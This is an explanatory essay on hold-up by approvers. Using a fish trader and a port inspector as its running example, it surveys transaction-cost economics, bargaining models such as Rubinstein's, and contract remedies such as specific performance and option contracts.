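# Hold-up by approvers: how those who must consent after an urgent investment is made can extract concessions

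## What hold-up is, and when an approval right creates it

Hold-up, in economics, means demanding better terms from a party because it has already made an investment it cannot fully recover elsewhere. The textbook examples mostly involve suppliers and buyers, but the power to give or refuse consent can be enough to make such a demand, even for a party that supplies nothing.

Suppose a trader buys fresh fish for a restaurant chain abroad. The trader has paid the boats, had the fish cut to the chain's order, packed it in the chain's own boxes and driven it to the port, where an inspector must sign a health certificate before the load can leave. The inspector looks the fish over and agrees that it is sound. But while the ice melts and the certificate is still unsigned, the inspector mentions that the port canteen pays far too much for its own fish and could use a cheaper supplier.

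The trader here is the investor, who spends first and needs consent later, and the inspector is the approver. The trader's spending on cutting, boxes and transport is a relationship-specific investment, meaning that it is worth more with one particular partner, or under one particular approval, than in any other use. If the inspector refuses, the trader can still sell the load for very little to a nearby plant that grinds fish into meal. That low price is the salvage value, the amount the investor can still recover without consent.

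Once an investor has paid for an investment, its quasi-rent is its value in its intended use minus its salvage value. The trader's quasi-rent is what the chain will pay on delivery, minus the remaining freight cost and the meal plant's offer. The money paid to the boats is not subtracted, because it is gone whether or not the inspector signs. The trader therefore does better to meet any demand that costs less than the quasi-rent than to refuse it, even if the trip as a whole then loses money.

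Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate this with a printing press. A publisher rents the press for $5,500 a day. Running it costs the owner $1,500 a day, and it would bring in $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is $3,000. If a second publisher on the spot would pay $3,500, the first can push the rent down only to about that level, which leaves $2,000 exposed. Without a second publisher, the full $3,000 is exposed. The owner is only breaking even at the original rent, because the press also carries $4,000 a day in fixed costs. A quasi-rent can therefore consist entirely of money the investor needs to recover what it spent, rather than profit that others might fairly want to share.

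Even if the port office had promised the trader in the spring that it would pass sound fish promptly, the promise would have left open how fast "promptly" is and who decides what counts as sound. Such a promise is an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not settle, in terms a court can enforce, what happens in every circumstance that matters. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) gives several reasons why long-term agreements have such gaps: people cannot foresee every contingency, they often cannot tell what the right adjustment is until the event arrives, and they may then disagree about what happened. It adds that a general clause in which both sides promise to behave responsibly would solve this if everybody meant it, but nobody can enforce one. When the inspector reopens the spring promise on the quay, the inspector and the trader are in renegotiation, which means bargaining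 over new terms after the original agreement was made and the investment sunk.

### The conditions

An approver is in a position to hold up an investor when four things are true together:

1. The investor has already sunk the cost.
2. The investor cannot easily turn to another approver.
3. Nobody fixed the terms of consent in advance.
4. The approver can gain from attaching conditions.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the problem mostly disappears. If the fish were in plain boxes and a local market paid the same price as the chain, the trader could sell them there instead. Williamson made the general point that unspecialized goods pose few hazards because each side can find someone else to deal with.

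Alternative approvers often disappear late. In the spring the trader could have chosen among several ports, but on the quay only one inspector is on duty. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, call this the "Fundamental Transformation": many parties could have competed for the work at the start, but once the winner has made investments specific to the relationship, each side depends on the other. The resulting power does not require a monopoly in the ordinary sense. Klein and colleagues stressed that it can appear even in a market with free entry, because moving an installed asset is expensive.

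Klein and colleagues pointed out that fixing the terms in advance, even in a clearly enforceable contract, leaves room for hold-up, because a lawsuit takes time and a party can use the threat of that delay to bargain. Tadelis and Williamson also list courts' inability to fill gaps and settle disputes promptly and knowledgeably as a source of hazard. A right to prompt inspection therefore protects the trader only if someone can enforce it before the fish spoils.

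People are most likely to overlook the condition that the approver gains something, I think because they picture cash. A concession is anything an approver obtains in return for consent: money, a favour, information, a change of policy or more authority. Cheap fish for the canteen is a concession, even though the inspector who wants it may receive no money.

In *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, Shavell (2007) asks why a party to an ordinary contract would believe and give in to a threat to walk out, when the party making the threat would owe damages for leaving. He answers that the threatening party may be too poor to pay, that damages may not cover the real loss, or that the threatening party may have counterclaims. An approver with discretion frequently doesn't need any of these conditions, because withholding a signature "pending further review" is usually not a breach. In this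 respect an approver's threat seems easier to believe than a supplier's, though less so where the approver also suffers from the delay.

### Before, between and after

Consent can come at three different times, and the investor's exposure depends heavily on which.

Suppose the trader needs permission before buying any fish. The inspector could ask for the canteen favour then too, and the trader might agree. But a trader who finds the demand too great can keep the money and do something else. The most the inspector can get is the profit the trader expects from the whole venture. Apart from the cost of applying, the trader has spent nothing yet, so the inspector cannot push the trader into a loss the trader expects.

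In the quay example, the trader needs the inspector's consent after paying but before the load can move. Refusal would leave the trader with only the salvage value, so the inspector can demand more than the trader's profit and take some of the money already spent.

Consent can also come after the action, which lawyers call ratification. Suppose the port releases urgent loads at once, on condition that a ministry confirms each shipment afterwards, and the chain withholds payment until it does. By then the fish has been delivered and possibly eaten. If the ministry refuses, the trader could be left with no payment, no fish and perhaps a penalty, so the salvage value can fall below zero. But refusing after delivery is awkward for the ministry too. If it would have to organize a recall, or explain to angry restaurants why it had rejected harmless fish, it may prefer to sign. Ratification exposes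 the investor, but whether it does so more than a signature on the quay depends on who bears the burden of undoing the shipment.

The later two cases are after-the-fact approval rights, which are rights to grant or refuse consent after the investment is made but before its return is secure. A person who must approve an action that an AI system has proposed and prepared (an AI-initiated action) holds such a right whenever a refusal would waste resources used in preparing it.

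Late approval exists because the approver knows more by then. An inspector, for example, cannot examine fish before they are caught. Moving approval ahead of the investment protects the investor but makes the check worse.

### When delay does the damage

So far the trader's weakness has come from sunk spending. The melting ice adds temporal specificity, which is dependence on performance or consent at a particular time, so that delay alone destroys value. The inspector can therefore put pressure on the trader by delaying approval, without ever refusing it.

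Tadelis and Williamson list temporal specificity as a form of asset specificity, alongside specificity in physical equipment, human skills and location. The idea applies naturally to food. In *Transaction-cost economics and the organization of agricultural transactions*, Masten (2000) attributes many of the contracting arrangements in farming to the perishability of the products and the fixed location of the investments, with examples including vegetable processing, bananas and tuna.

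Delay can also be costly when the goods don't rot. Klein and colleagues used timing to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A book can wait, so its publisher can use a press anywhere in the country. A newspaper publisher whose press owner pulls out has a serious problem the same day. Magazines fall in between, and their publishers tend to rely on outside printers under long-term contracts. In *Beckwith v. Frisbie*, an 1859 Vermont case that Shavell recounts, a canal boat owner refused to release a shipment of oats unless the shipper paid more than they had agreed. Oats keep well enough, but their price was falling and the shipper wanted to sell, so he paid.

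The investment doesn't have to be large, either. Hubbard (2001) remarks that specificity often comes from ordinary sources such as search costs, transport costs or a mismatch in time between supply and demand. This matters for approvals because many urgent requests involve modest preparation and a short window. A small investment that must be used within an hour can leave its owner in a weaker position than a large one that can wait a month.

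Hold-up does more harm through what people do in anticipation of it than through the cheap fish the canteen gets. Shavell describes three kinds of waste. The party with leverage may put effort into creating the emergency, as an inspector might by scheduling inspections for the hour when the ice runs low. The potential victim may overspend on protection, like a barge owner who carries a spare engine so that the barge never needs a tow. Klein and colleagues likewise expected that the publisher in their example might keep standby presses that would otherwise not be worth having. And people may invest less in the first place, since somebody else will take part of the return. A trader who learns how the port works may switch to plain boxes or frozen fish, or stop exporting.

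### What hold-up is not

An inspector who refuses to sign because the fish is warm is using the approval right for its intended purpose, to refuse on the merits, so this is not hold-up. The same is true if the inspector agrees to sign once the trader repacks the fish with fresh ice. This condition costs the trader money, but unlike the canteen request, it fixes the defect that would have justified a refusal.

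Outsiders have trouble telling a genuine concern from a bargaining tactic, and this is probably the main practical problem with hold-up. Klein and colleagues noted that a press owner who wants more rent can allege breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs, and that such claims are hard to disprove in court. Similarly, an inspector who says "I'd like another look in the morning" may be careful or may be bargaining, and the delay has the same effect on the fish in either case.

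A fee set in advance isn't hold-up either, even if it is steep. A charge becomes hold-up when the approver sets or raises it after the investor can no longer back out without a large loss. If the port posts its charge for night inspections, the trader can include it in the calculation before buying, and not buy if the deal would be unprofitable. Such a fee can also do some good. Shavell observes that high prices for help in an emergency give people a reason to be available. An electrician might need some inducement to stay by the phone at weekends, and the same is presumably true of inspectors.

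Hold-up also differs from a bribe to approve a request that doesn't qualify. If a trader pays the inspector to sign for bad fish, both of them gain and the diners lose. In hold-up, the request deserved consent all along, and the investor loses. Demanding cash to sign for sound fish may well be a crime too, and people commonly call both bribery. But the two call for different remedies. Taking away the inspector's power to refuse would end the hold-up over good fish, but it would also let all the bad fish through.

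Shavell uses the word more broadly, for any very disadvantageous demand that a party accepts out of substantial need. This includes a stranded ship's bargain with the only tug in sight, even though the ship's owner made no investment that depended on the tug's consent. The narrower meaning, tied to an earlier investment, fits approvals better because it points to the timing of consent as something one could change.

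### Where the idea came from

Shavell thinks the term "hold-up" may have entered the economics of contracts with Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*. Goldberg treated the regulation of an industry as a long-term collective contract and argued that economists had overstated the case against it. As Klein and colleagues summarize him, some regulation protects people from losing their quasi-rents; he spoke of a "right to be served". So in one of the earliest uses of the term, government protects against hold-up. Klein and colleagues soon added in a footnote that private investors in politically unstable countries face the same danger from governments.

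Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) asked why firms sometimes make a thing themselves instead of buying it. They answered that common ownership can be cheaper than policing a contract when large "appropriable" quasi-rents are at stake. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein 1988), which revisits the disputed case of General Motors and Fisher Body, treats that term as another name for hold-up potential. Williamson had been working on the same question since 1971. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he recalls that he first took his 1971 paper for a stand-alone effort, and only later saw that incomplete contracts and mutual dependence turned up in many other settings. His 1979 article extended the analysis to labour, regulation and family dealings, and his book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) developed it at length.

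These accounts were mostly verbal. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart modeled the problem formally in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and showed how who holds that right changes the bargaining after the investments are made, and therefore how much each side invests beforehand. The port inspector owns neither the fish nor the truck, but controls one decision that the trader's contracts could not settle in advance.

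## Bargaining models: how much an approver can take and what urgency adds

Economists who model hold-up study how much of the quasi-rent the approver gets and how that affects the decision to invest. Most of their results can be illustrated with simple numbers for the trader's load. Suppose the restaurant chain will pay V = 100 on delivery, net of the remaining freight. Buying and packing the fish costs c = 60, and the meal plant offers a salvage value of s = 20. A party's bargaining share is the fraction of the amount at stake that it obtains in negotiation, and the inspector's share, b, is one half. For simplicity, assume that a concession that costs the trader 1 is worth 1 to the inspector.

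### The price of the veto and the price of lateness

Once the trader has spent the 60, the quasi-rent is V − s = 80. The inspector takes half of it, b(V − s) = 40. The trader keeps 60 of the chain's money, which just covers the cost, so the trip makes no profit.

If the two had bargained in the spring, before the trader bought any fish, they would have divided the profit on the whole venture, V − c = 40. The inspector would have taken b(V − c) = 20 and the trader would have earned 20.

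So half of what the inspector takes on the quay is the price of the veto itself, which anyone who can block a profitable venture can charge, regardless of timing. The other 20 is due to hold-up. In general, the hold-up part is b(V − s) − b(V − c) = b(c − s), the inspector's share of the money the trader cannot get back. V drops out, so a more valuable load raises the price of the veto but leaves the hold-up part unchanged.

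Moving approval to the spring would therefore save the trader 20, but saving the other 20 would require a weaker veto. If the meal plant paid 60 for the fish, the timing of approval would make no difference.

### The shipment that never leaves

If the cost rises to 61, the inspector still takes 40, because V and s haven't changed. That would leave the trader with 60, which is 1 less than the cost, so a trader who sees this coming doesn't buy the fish. The two of them lose a shipment that would have been worth 39 to them together. The inspector would have settled for 39 if there had been a way to promise it.

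Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, worked this out for a firm that buys equipment and then bargains with a union over wages. Grout showed that if the union has any power, the firm invests less than it would under binding contracts. It behaves as if capital had a higher price, which depends on the purchase price and the resale value and rises with the union's power. For the trader, this implicit price is (c − bs)/(1 − b), or (60 − 10)/0.5 = 100, so the trader will ship fish that costs 60 only if it is worth at least 100.

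Grout also found a level of union power above which the union itself does worse without binding contracts. The same happens at the port. With a share of 0.6, the inspector would take 48 on the quay, but the trader would lose 8 on the trip and so would stay at home, leaving the inspector with nothing. With a cost of 60, one half is the largest share at which the trader will still make the trip. An inspector who understands this would like a reputation for restraint, but the trader knows that once a load is on the quay, restraint only costs the inspector money.

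Schmitz (2012), in *The hold-up problem, innovations, and limited liability*, states the general rule that investors invest more when they expect to have more bargaining power, and invest nothing if the other side has all the power and the investment has no other use. Schmitz's model also gives a simple way to picture b, with chance deciding which side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If b is one half, the inspector takes all 80 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 40.

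An exception arises when the investor still has work to do after the bargain. Schmitz considers an inventor with no money who must put in effort that the customer cannot observe. The customer can't fine someone who has nothing, so it has to offer a reward for success, and the reward has to be larger when the remaining work is harder. In Schmitz's example, a high-quality innovation adds 3 to what the two can earn together but about 4.1 to the reward, so an inventor with no bargaining power invests too much. An approver may face a similar limit if its concession comes out of proceeds that a penniless investor has yet to earn.

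### Where the bargaining share comes from

So far the one-half share is only an assumption. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how the two sides' patience can determine their shares. In his model they take turns proposing a split, and the other side either accepts or waits a round to make its own proposal. Each side has a discount factor, which is how much one unit received next round is worth to it now. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a round reduces the prize's value by a tenth.

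The solution takes two steps. Let x be the trader's share when the trader proposes, and y the inspector's share when the inspector proposes. Neither side needs to offer the other more than the other could get by waiting. When the trader proposes, the inspector must therefore get dA·y, where dA is the approver's discount factor, so x = 1 − dA·y. When the inspector proposes, the trader must get dI·x, where dI is the investor's discount factor, so y = 1 − dI·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

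x = (1 − dA) / (1 − dI·dA).

In this solution the first offer is always accepted, so no delay occurs, but the threat of delay still determines the terms.

| Trader's discount factor | Inspector's discount factor | Trader's share, trader proposes first | Trader's share, inspector proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 5% | 4% |
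| 0.99 | 0.8 | 96% | 95% |

If both discount factors are 0.9, the inspector takes roughly 40, as in the original example. If the trader's is 0.8 and the inspector's is 0.99, the trader gets only about 4 of the 80 at stake, even when making the first offer. Including the 20 of salvage value, the trader recovers about 24 of the 60 spent.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome of this alternating-offers game approaches the formula used above as the loss from one more round becomes negligible. In that formula, each side gets what it would have without a deal plus a share of the gain from dealing. If the parties settle because they fear that talks will collapse, the no-deal payoff is what each would have after a collapse. If they settle only because they dislike waiting, it is what each receives while talks continue.

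Subtracting the trader's 20 from V is right if the talks may break down at any moment and send the fish to the meal plant. If the two sides are only impatient, the trader earns nothing while waiting and gets the 20 only by leaving the talks. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that such an option has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would take it, and their experiment supported this over the conventional treatment. On that view, the two sides divide the full 100. The trader gets 50, which is better than 20, so the threat to sell to the meal plant is empty. The inspector takes 50, the trader loses 10 on the trip, and the part due to hold-up grows from 20 to 30.

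The meal plant still limits how little the trader will accept. The impatient trader in the table would get only about 5 out of 100 and would rather sell the fish for meal, so the inspector has to leave the trader about 20 and can take about 80. V − s is therefore the most the inspector can take under either treatment, while b(V − s) may understate what the inspector takes in a more balanced negotiation.

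### When urgency favours the approver

A melting load does not necessarily weaken the trader, as the first three rows of the table show. If the prize shrinks by a fifth every hour, an inspector who stalls for an hour also has less to gain, because any concession has to come out of what is left. Both sides then have a discount factor of 0.8, and the split stays near the middle. Even when half the prize disappears each round, the gain goes to whoever proposes first, and that could be the trader.

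Urgency favours the approver when the approver loses less by waiting than the investor does. Suppose the fish is frozen and keeps its value, but the trader has a loan to repay this week, while the inspector draws a salary and has no use for the money before the end of the month. The inspector gets nearly everything, even though the shared prize isn't shrinking. When bargaining rounds are very short, the split depends only on the ratio of the two sides' impatience. An approver who loses value a third as fast as the investor gets about three quarters of the prize.

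The result is harsher for the trader if each round of waiting has a fixed cost. Suppose the trader pays 3 an hour for ice and a waiting driver, and the inspector loses 2 an hour in other work. If the inspector makes the first offer, the inspector takes the whole 80. If the trader makes it, the trader keeps 2, the inspector's cost of another hour, and gives up 78. Whoever proposes can demand an amount equal to the other side's cost of another hour's delay, so over two rounds the inspector gains 3 and gives back 2, a net gain of 1. Because the game has no end, even a penny's difference in hourly costs would accumulate until nothing remained to take.

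Rubinstein only allowed offers that divide the surplus. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) shows that the side with lower costs can take more than the whole surplus, up to whatever maximum the rules allow, if it may ask for that much and the other side cannot leave without its agreement. The weaker side pays because every further round costs it money, even if it gets nothing in the end. If each side has the right to walk away when it receives an offer, the most either can take is again the surplus.

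A trader on the quay has that right because the meal plant will take the load without a certificate. An investor waiting for ratification may not have it if the action is complete and penalties build up until somebody signs.

The costs of waiting don't have to be financial. Schweighofer-Kodritsch adds a small benefit from having the bargaining over, and derives how large it must be to create the trap. With the 0.8 and 0.99 from the table and 80 at stake, a benefit of just over 3 is enough. A trader who would pay that much to stop arguing could end up worse off than with no deal, if there were no way to leave. Schweighofer-Kodritsch notes that experiments with fixed costs have matched the theory much better than experiments with discounting, which is some reason to take such an extreme prediction seriously.

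### The last word before a deadline

A deadline changes the problem because it ends the exchange of offers. Suppose the ship leaves at six, the load is worth nothing to the chain after that, and there is time for one more offer. If the inspector makes that offer, the trader can accept it or sell to the meal plant for 20. The inspector can therefore demand 80, or slightly less, which leaves the trader with 20 and a loss of 40 on the trip.

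A deadline is worth as much to the trader as to the inspector if the trader makes the final offer. The trader can then offer next to nothing, and an inspector who cares only about the concession accepts, because after six there is nothing left to ask for. The trader keeps the whole 80. Adding the salvage value and subtracting the 60 leaves 40, the full profit on the venture.

Starting the talks earlier doesn't help the trader much. If everyone knows that the inspector will make the last offer, a trader who wants to settle one round earlier must offer the present value of what the inspector would get in the last round. At a discount factor of 0.99 this is 79.2 instead of 80, so the trader saves 0.8.

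Approvers probably make the final offer more often than investors do, because they control the signature and can delay replying until there's time for only one more exchange. But a trader could hand the inspector a written offer at ten to six and switch off the phone. The inspector can then only accept it or let the ship sail, which is awkward if the port authority will ask why sound fish were left behind.

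The parties may not avoid these problems by settling early, because bargainers tend to settle at the last moment. *Dominance and Equilibrium in Two-Person Alternating-Offer Bargaining with an Endogenous Deadline* finds this deadline effect even when the prize starts to decay only after the deadline and the deadline itself is a matter of choice.

If each side has its own deadline and keeps it secret, making an offer is risky because a generous one suggests that time is running out. Both may then prefer to wait until one has to give in. That will usually be the investor, since an approver with no deadline can wait longer.

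### Why deals still fail

In the models so far, the two sides know everything about each other and agree at once, so no fish is wasted. Real inspectors and traders sometimes fail to agree, in good part because the inspector doesn't know how badly the trader needs the signature.

Suppose that half of all traders are like the one above. Consent is worth 80 to them tonight but only 50 in the morning, because the fish loses quality overnight. The other half have plenty of ice and a local buyer who would pay 68. For them, consent is worth 32 tonight and 30 in the morning. The inspector can't tell the two kinds of trader apart and, we assume for simplicity, loses nothing by waiting.

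If the inspector can make only one demand, tonight, the sensible choices are 32, which every trader would pay, and 80, which only the urgent half would pay. Demanding 80 brings in an average of 40 per trader, so the inspector demands 80. The traders with a local buyer walk away, and each time this happens the two sides lose 32 that they could have shared, even though both acted rationally.

If the inspector can also wait until morning, the inspector can use delay to tell which traders are urgent. The inspector asks for 60 tonight and, if the trader refuses, for 30 tomorrow. An urgent trader keeps 20 by paying tonight and would also keep 20 by waiting, since consent will then be worth 50 and cost 30, so the trader may as well pay tonight. A trader with a local buyer waits. The inspector averages 45, more than either single demand brings in, but some of the value is lost when a trader waits.

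The urgent trader keeps 20 of the quasi-rent here, whereas the single final demand of 80 left nothing. The inspector can no longer get 80 tonight because the trader knows the price will fall. An approver who could credibly refuse ever to lower a demand would take more from urgent traders but lose more of the other traders.

Asking traders how urgent their need is doesn't settle the matter. A trader may claim to be desperate in order to get to the front of the queue, then want to seem relaxed about the timing an hour later when facing a demand. Waiting is more convincing than either claim because the trader gives something up by doing it.

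This test can work less well when the approver is in a stronger position. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller facing buyers who value the goods differently. Buyers with low valuations answer slowly to show that they won't pay much. If the seller can leave and sell on the open market, answering slowly becomes risky, so low-valuation buyers can't use it as freely to set themselves apart. High-valuation buyers then cannot always accept at once, and the seller ends up worse off for having the option to leave. An inspector with a long queue of other traders might have the same problem.

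Private information also complicates the rule that investors with more bargaining power invest more. An earlier paper by Schmitz, *Incomplete contracts, the hold-up problem, and asymmetric information* (2008), finds that the rule holds when only one side has private information, but can fail when both do. In most approvals, both sides may well have private information. The trader knows how urgent the shipment is, and the inspector knows how much trouble a refusal would cause at the office.

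Delay can also occur when neither side has secrets, however. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), what each party receives during a round of disagreement depends on how they treat each other in that round. For example, an inspector might order extra checks, and the trader might complain to the ministry. If both are patient enough, they can still delay agreement even though they are fully rational and have perfect information, so a long standoff over a signature doesn't prove that someone is hiding something.

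In their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argue that the crucial cost of using markets is the cost of bargaining over short-term arrangements between independent parties. Williamson had put most weight on the specificity of assets. Bringing the parties into one organization also has costs, which Milgrom and Roberts call influence costs. People spend effort trying to sway whoever has discretion, and the organization spends more effort trying to contain them. An employee who needs a manager's signature may therefore face a problem close to that of parties bargaining in a market.

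### Investing while the talks go on

In all these models the trader finishes spending before the bargaining starts. People can often keep investing while they negotiate, which can weaken hold-up.

Yeon-Koo Che and József Sákovics showed this in 2004, and their *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question* (2019) explains the intuition. If an investor holds back today but the other party expects the investment tomorrow, that party offers worse terms today. Holding back no longer gets the investor a better deal, so the investor may as well invest now.

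Suppose the fish is already on the quay and the trader can spend 12 on better packing that raises V from 100 to 120 and leaves the salvage value at 20. With one round of bargaining and equal shares, the trader would gain only 10 from the better packing, which is less than it costs, so the trader doesn't buy it. In the 2019 version of the model, talks can continue after a failed round, with some chance of collapse each time. If both sides expect the trader to improve the packing at the next opportunity, the inspector asks for more than 40 even from a trader who hasn't done it yet. With these numbers, the better packing is worth its cost as long as the talks have at least a one-in-three chance of surviving each failed round.

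The result depends on those expectations. If both sides expect the trader never to improve the packing, that expectation is also self-fulfilling. Che and Sákovics claim only that an efficient outcome is possible.

Che and Sákovics found that once the investor has spent the money, the two sides split the gains just as they would in the one-round model, so the approver takes no less. The investor does have a stronger reason to spend a little more, given that the parties will trade. But someone who expects to lose on the venture as a whole still stays out, so the shipment that costs 61 is still not sent.

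Urgency makes hold-up worse. In Che and Sákovics's model, the standard predictions return when the talks are likely to collapse after one round. An investor with only an hour to spare gains little from a threat that depends on what both sides expect to happen tomorrow. The 2019 paper is mostly about how contracts can help by changing what happens if the parties don't trade.

Investors can also divide the investment into small pieces. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, start from a case in which the buyer has so much power that the seller invests nothing, and show that a seller who invests gradually can reach an outcome with positive investment. A trader who sends ten small lots, for example, can stop after the third if the inspector demands too much, so the inspector has future lots to lose. This works less well if everyone knows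 which lot is the last, because the inspector has no reason to hold back on that one. A trader who foresees this may not send it, which leaves the inspector less to lose on the lot before it. The investment must also be divisible. A trader who needs one signature for a single load that must leave tonight has nothing to withhold, and if several approvers must sign in turn, the trader has even more at stake by the time the last one signs.

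## Contract models: which agreements protect the investor

A trader who has nothing to withhold on the quay needs protection arranged beforehand. *Contracting on Time* lists four solutions that economists have proposed since Oliver Hart and John Moore published their model of renegotiation in 1988: remedies for breach, options, rules about who holds the bargaining power, and ownership. Repeated dealing and competition can also protect the trader, with or without a written agreement.

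### Fixing the fee in advance

Suppose the port agrees in the spring to sign for any sound load at a fee of 20. The trader then keeps 80 of the chain's 100, whatever the fish cost. The trader now sends the load that cost 61, which wasn't sent when the fee was open to negotiation, and earns 19 on it. The better packing, which costs 12 and adds 20 to the load's value, is now worth buying because the inspector no longer takes half of the increase.

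The fee has this effect only if the inspector must sign when the fish is sound. An inspector who can still refuse can ask for more than the fee, because the trader still has 60 to lose. The agreement therefore needs a duty to sign and a remedy if the inspector breaks that duty.

Edlin and Reichelstein, in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (1996), compare two legal remedies. Specific performance means that a court orders a party to do what it promised. Expectation damages allow a party to break its promise if it pays enough to leave the other side as well off as performance would have. In their model, a buyer and a seller fix a price and a quantity, and the seller then invests in cutting costs. Afterward, the two learn how much is worth trading and renegotiate.

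Suppose the trader can buy a packing machine that saves 1 per crate. The chain is equally likely to need 50 or 150 crates, and the two sides split any gains from renegotiation equally. The table shows how much of the saving the trader keeps.

| | Chain needs 50 | Chain needs 150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total saving from the machine | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Trader keeps, no agreement | 25 | 75 | 50 |
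| Trader keeps, 100 crates agreed, specific performance | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| Trader keeps, 100 crates agreed, expectation damages | 100 | 125 | 112.5 |

Without an agreement, the trader would not buy a machine that costs 80, even though it saves 100 on average. The trader would buy it under a contract for 100 crates enforced by specific performance. When the chain needs 150 crates, the two sides must bargain over the extra 50, and the chain takes half of the saving on those. Edlin and Reichelstein call this loss a hold-up tax. When the chain needs only 50, it must pay the trader to release it from buying the other 50. The machine makes those crates cheaper to produce, so the trader can ask more for the release. The trader keeps 75, more than the machine saves. Edlin and Reichelstein call this excess a breach subsidy, and it cancels the tax if the contract sets the right quantity.

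Under specific performance, the right quantity is the same for any fixed bargaining share. That quantity can also give both sides the right incentive to invest, if each investment saves or adds a constant amount per crate. Expectation damages protect the trader too much at 100 crates, because the trader would keep 112.5 on average and so would buy a machine costing 110. Agreeing on about 83 crates corrects this. But the chain, which breaks the agreement, receives no breach subsidy, so it would then invest too little in its own freezers. Edlin and Reichelstein conclude that damages work well when one side invests but poorly when both do.

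If neither side would go to court to enforce the agreement, it has no effect on the bargaining, and hold-up returns. Edlin and Reichelstein avoid this by having the parties set a price at which one of them would always want to enforce the contract. They leave out the costs of litigation and negotiation, which is a serious omission when the goods are fish on ice. To award damages, a court must also estimate what the trader lost.

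Approvals are also usually all or nothing, which makes overprotection more likely. Suppose the port promised to pay the trader the full 100 whenever it refused a load. The trader would then buy fish with only a 40 percent chance of passing. That fish costs 60 but is worth only 52 on average, counting the 20 that the meal plant pays for a refused load.

Fixing the criteria in advance avoids this. If the port promises to sign for any load below two degrees that passes a listed set of tests, the trader still bears the risk that the fish is bad, but the inspector can't reject a load on a whim. Fixed criteria fail when a test calls for judgment or a load has a problem that nobody thought to list. They can also let through fish that passes every test but is unsafe to eat.

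### Options and the right to make the last offer

An option contract gives one party the right to decide whether a trade happens. In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) give this right to the seller, and the buyer pays one amount if the seller delivers and another if not. They show that if courts can verify delivery, this contract is enough for efficient investment and efficient trade, with no further rules for renegotiation.

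In the approval case, the trader would hold an option to demand release of the fish for a fee of 20. Release leaves the trader with 80, while the meal plant pays only 20, so the trader would use the option. The inspector no longer decides whether to release the fish, and so can't charge more for doing it. But if the inspector can claim that the fish was warm and nobody can check, the option is no better than a promise. The option may also expire, so an inspector who can't be found that afternoon could defeat it.

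Tröger (2002), in *Double Auctions, Ex-Post Participation Constraints, and the Hold-Up Problem*, points out that option contracts and similar arrangements need tailoring to the parties' circumstances. He also shows that they can fail if neither side will accept a loss once the facts are known, production costs are high compared with the value of the goods, and the price cannot depend on what each side invested. An agreement may then require one side to take a loss in some outcomes in return for gains in others, and a small trader may be unable to pay when the loss occurs.

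*Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* considers an investor who builds up an asset that is worth more to the other party. Options work perfectly if the investment also raises the asset's value to the investor enough, because this strengthens the investor's bargaining position. Otherwise a perfect result is difficult to achieve and often impossible. Packing fish in the chain's own boxes is an unfavourable case because the boxes make the load harder to sell to anyone else.

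Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey went further in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (1994) by writing the bargaining procedure into the contract. The contract sets a default trade, which applies if talks fail, and arranges the talks so that one party receives the whole gain from changing it. That party then has an incentive to invest well. The default trade is set at a level that gives the other party the same incentive. At the port, the equivalent would be a rule that the trader makes the last offer before the ship sails. In the earlier example, making that offer was worth the whole quasi-rent of 80.

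Edlin and Reichelstein doubt that such a procedure would hold. It relies on penalties that courts might refuse to enforce. A party that rejects a final offer can usually expect more talks, because both sides still have something to gain. If a court orders a seller to produce five units when seven would be better, it is unlikely to stop the parties from trading the other two. A buyer will accept an offer that leaves it no gain only if it is certain that more talks would bring it nothing. A real deadline, such as a ship's departure, may end the talks more reliably than a contract clause.

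### When the approver benefits from the investment

The arrangements so far work best when the spending benefits the investor, as the packing machine does. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, studied "cooperative" investments, which directly benefit the other party. They found that if the two sides cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract may do no better than bargaining afterwards without one. According to Itoh and Morita (2009), in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem*, this result holds however the two sides split the gains from bargaining, if the investment benefits only the other party. If it benefits both sides but mostly the other party, the result holds for a middle range of splits.

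For example, suppose each load the port releases costs it 20 in follow-up checks. The trader can spend 12 to put temperature recorders in the boxes, which would make those checks unnecessary. The recorders don't directly benefit the trader. Both sides can see whether the recorders work, but a court can't. The money for the fish is already spent, and the two sides have equal bargaining power.

1. With no agreement and no recorders, consent creates a gain of 60, which is the chain's 100 minus the salvage value of 20 and the checks. The trader ends up with 20 plus half the gain, or 50. With recorders the gain is 80 and the trader ends up with 60. The trader won't spend 12 to gain 10, although the recorders would save the port 20.
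2. With a fixed fee of 45, the trader keeps 55 with or without recorders. The reward for buying them falls from 10 to nothing, so a fixed fee is worse than no agreement.
3. The agreement could lower the fee for recorders that work. Because no court can check them, it would have to rely on what the two sides report, and it would have to settle what happens if the trader reports that they work and the port denies it.
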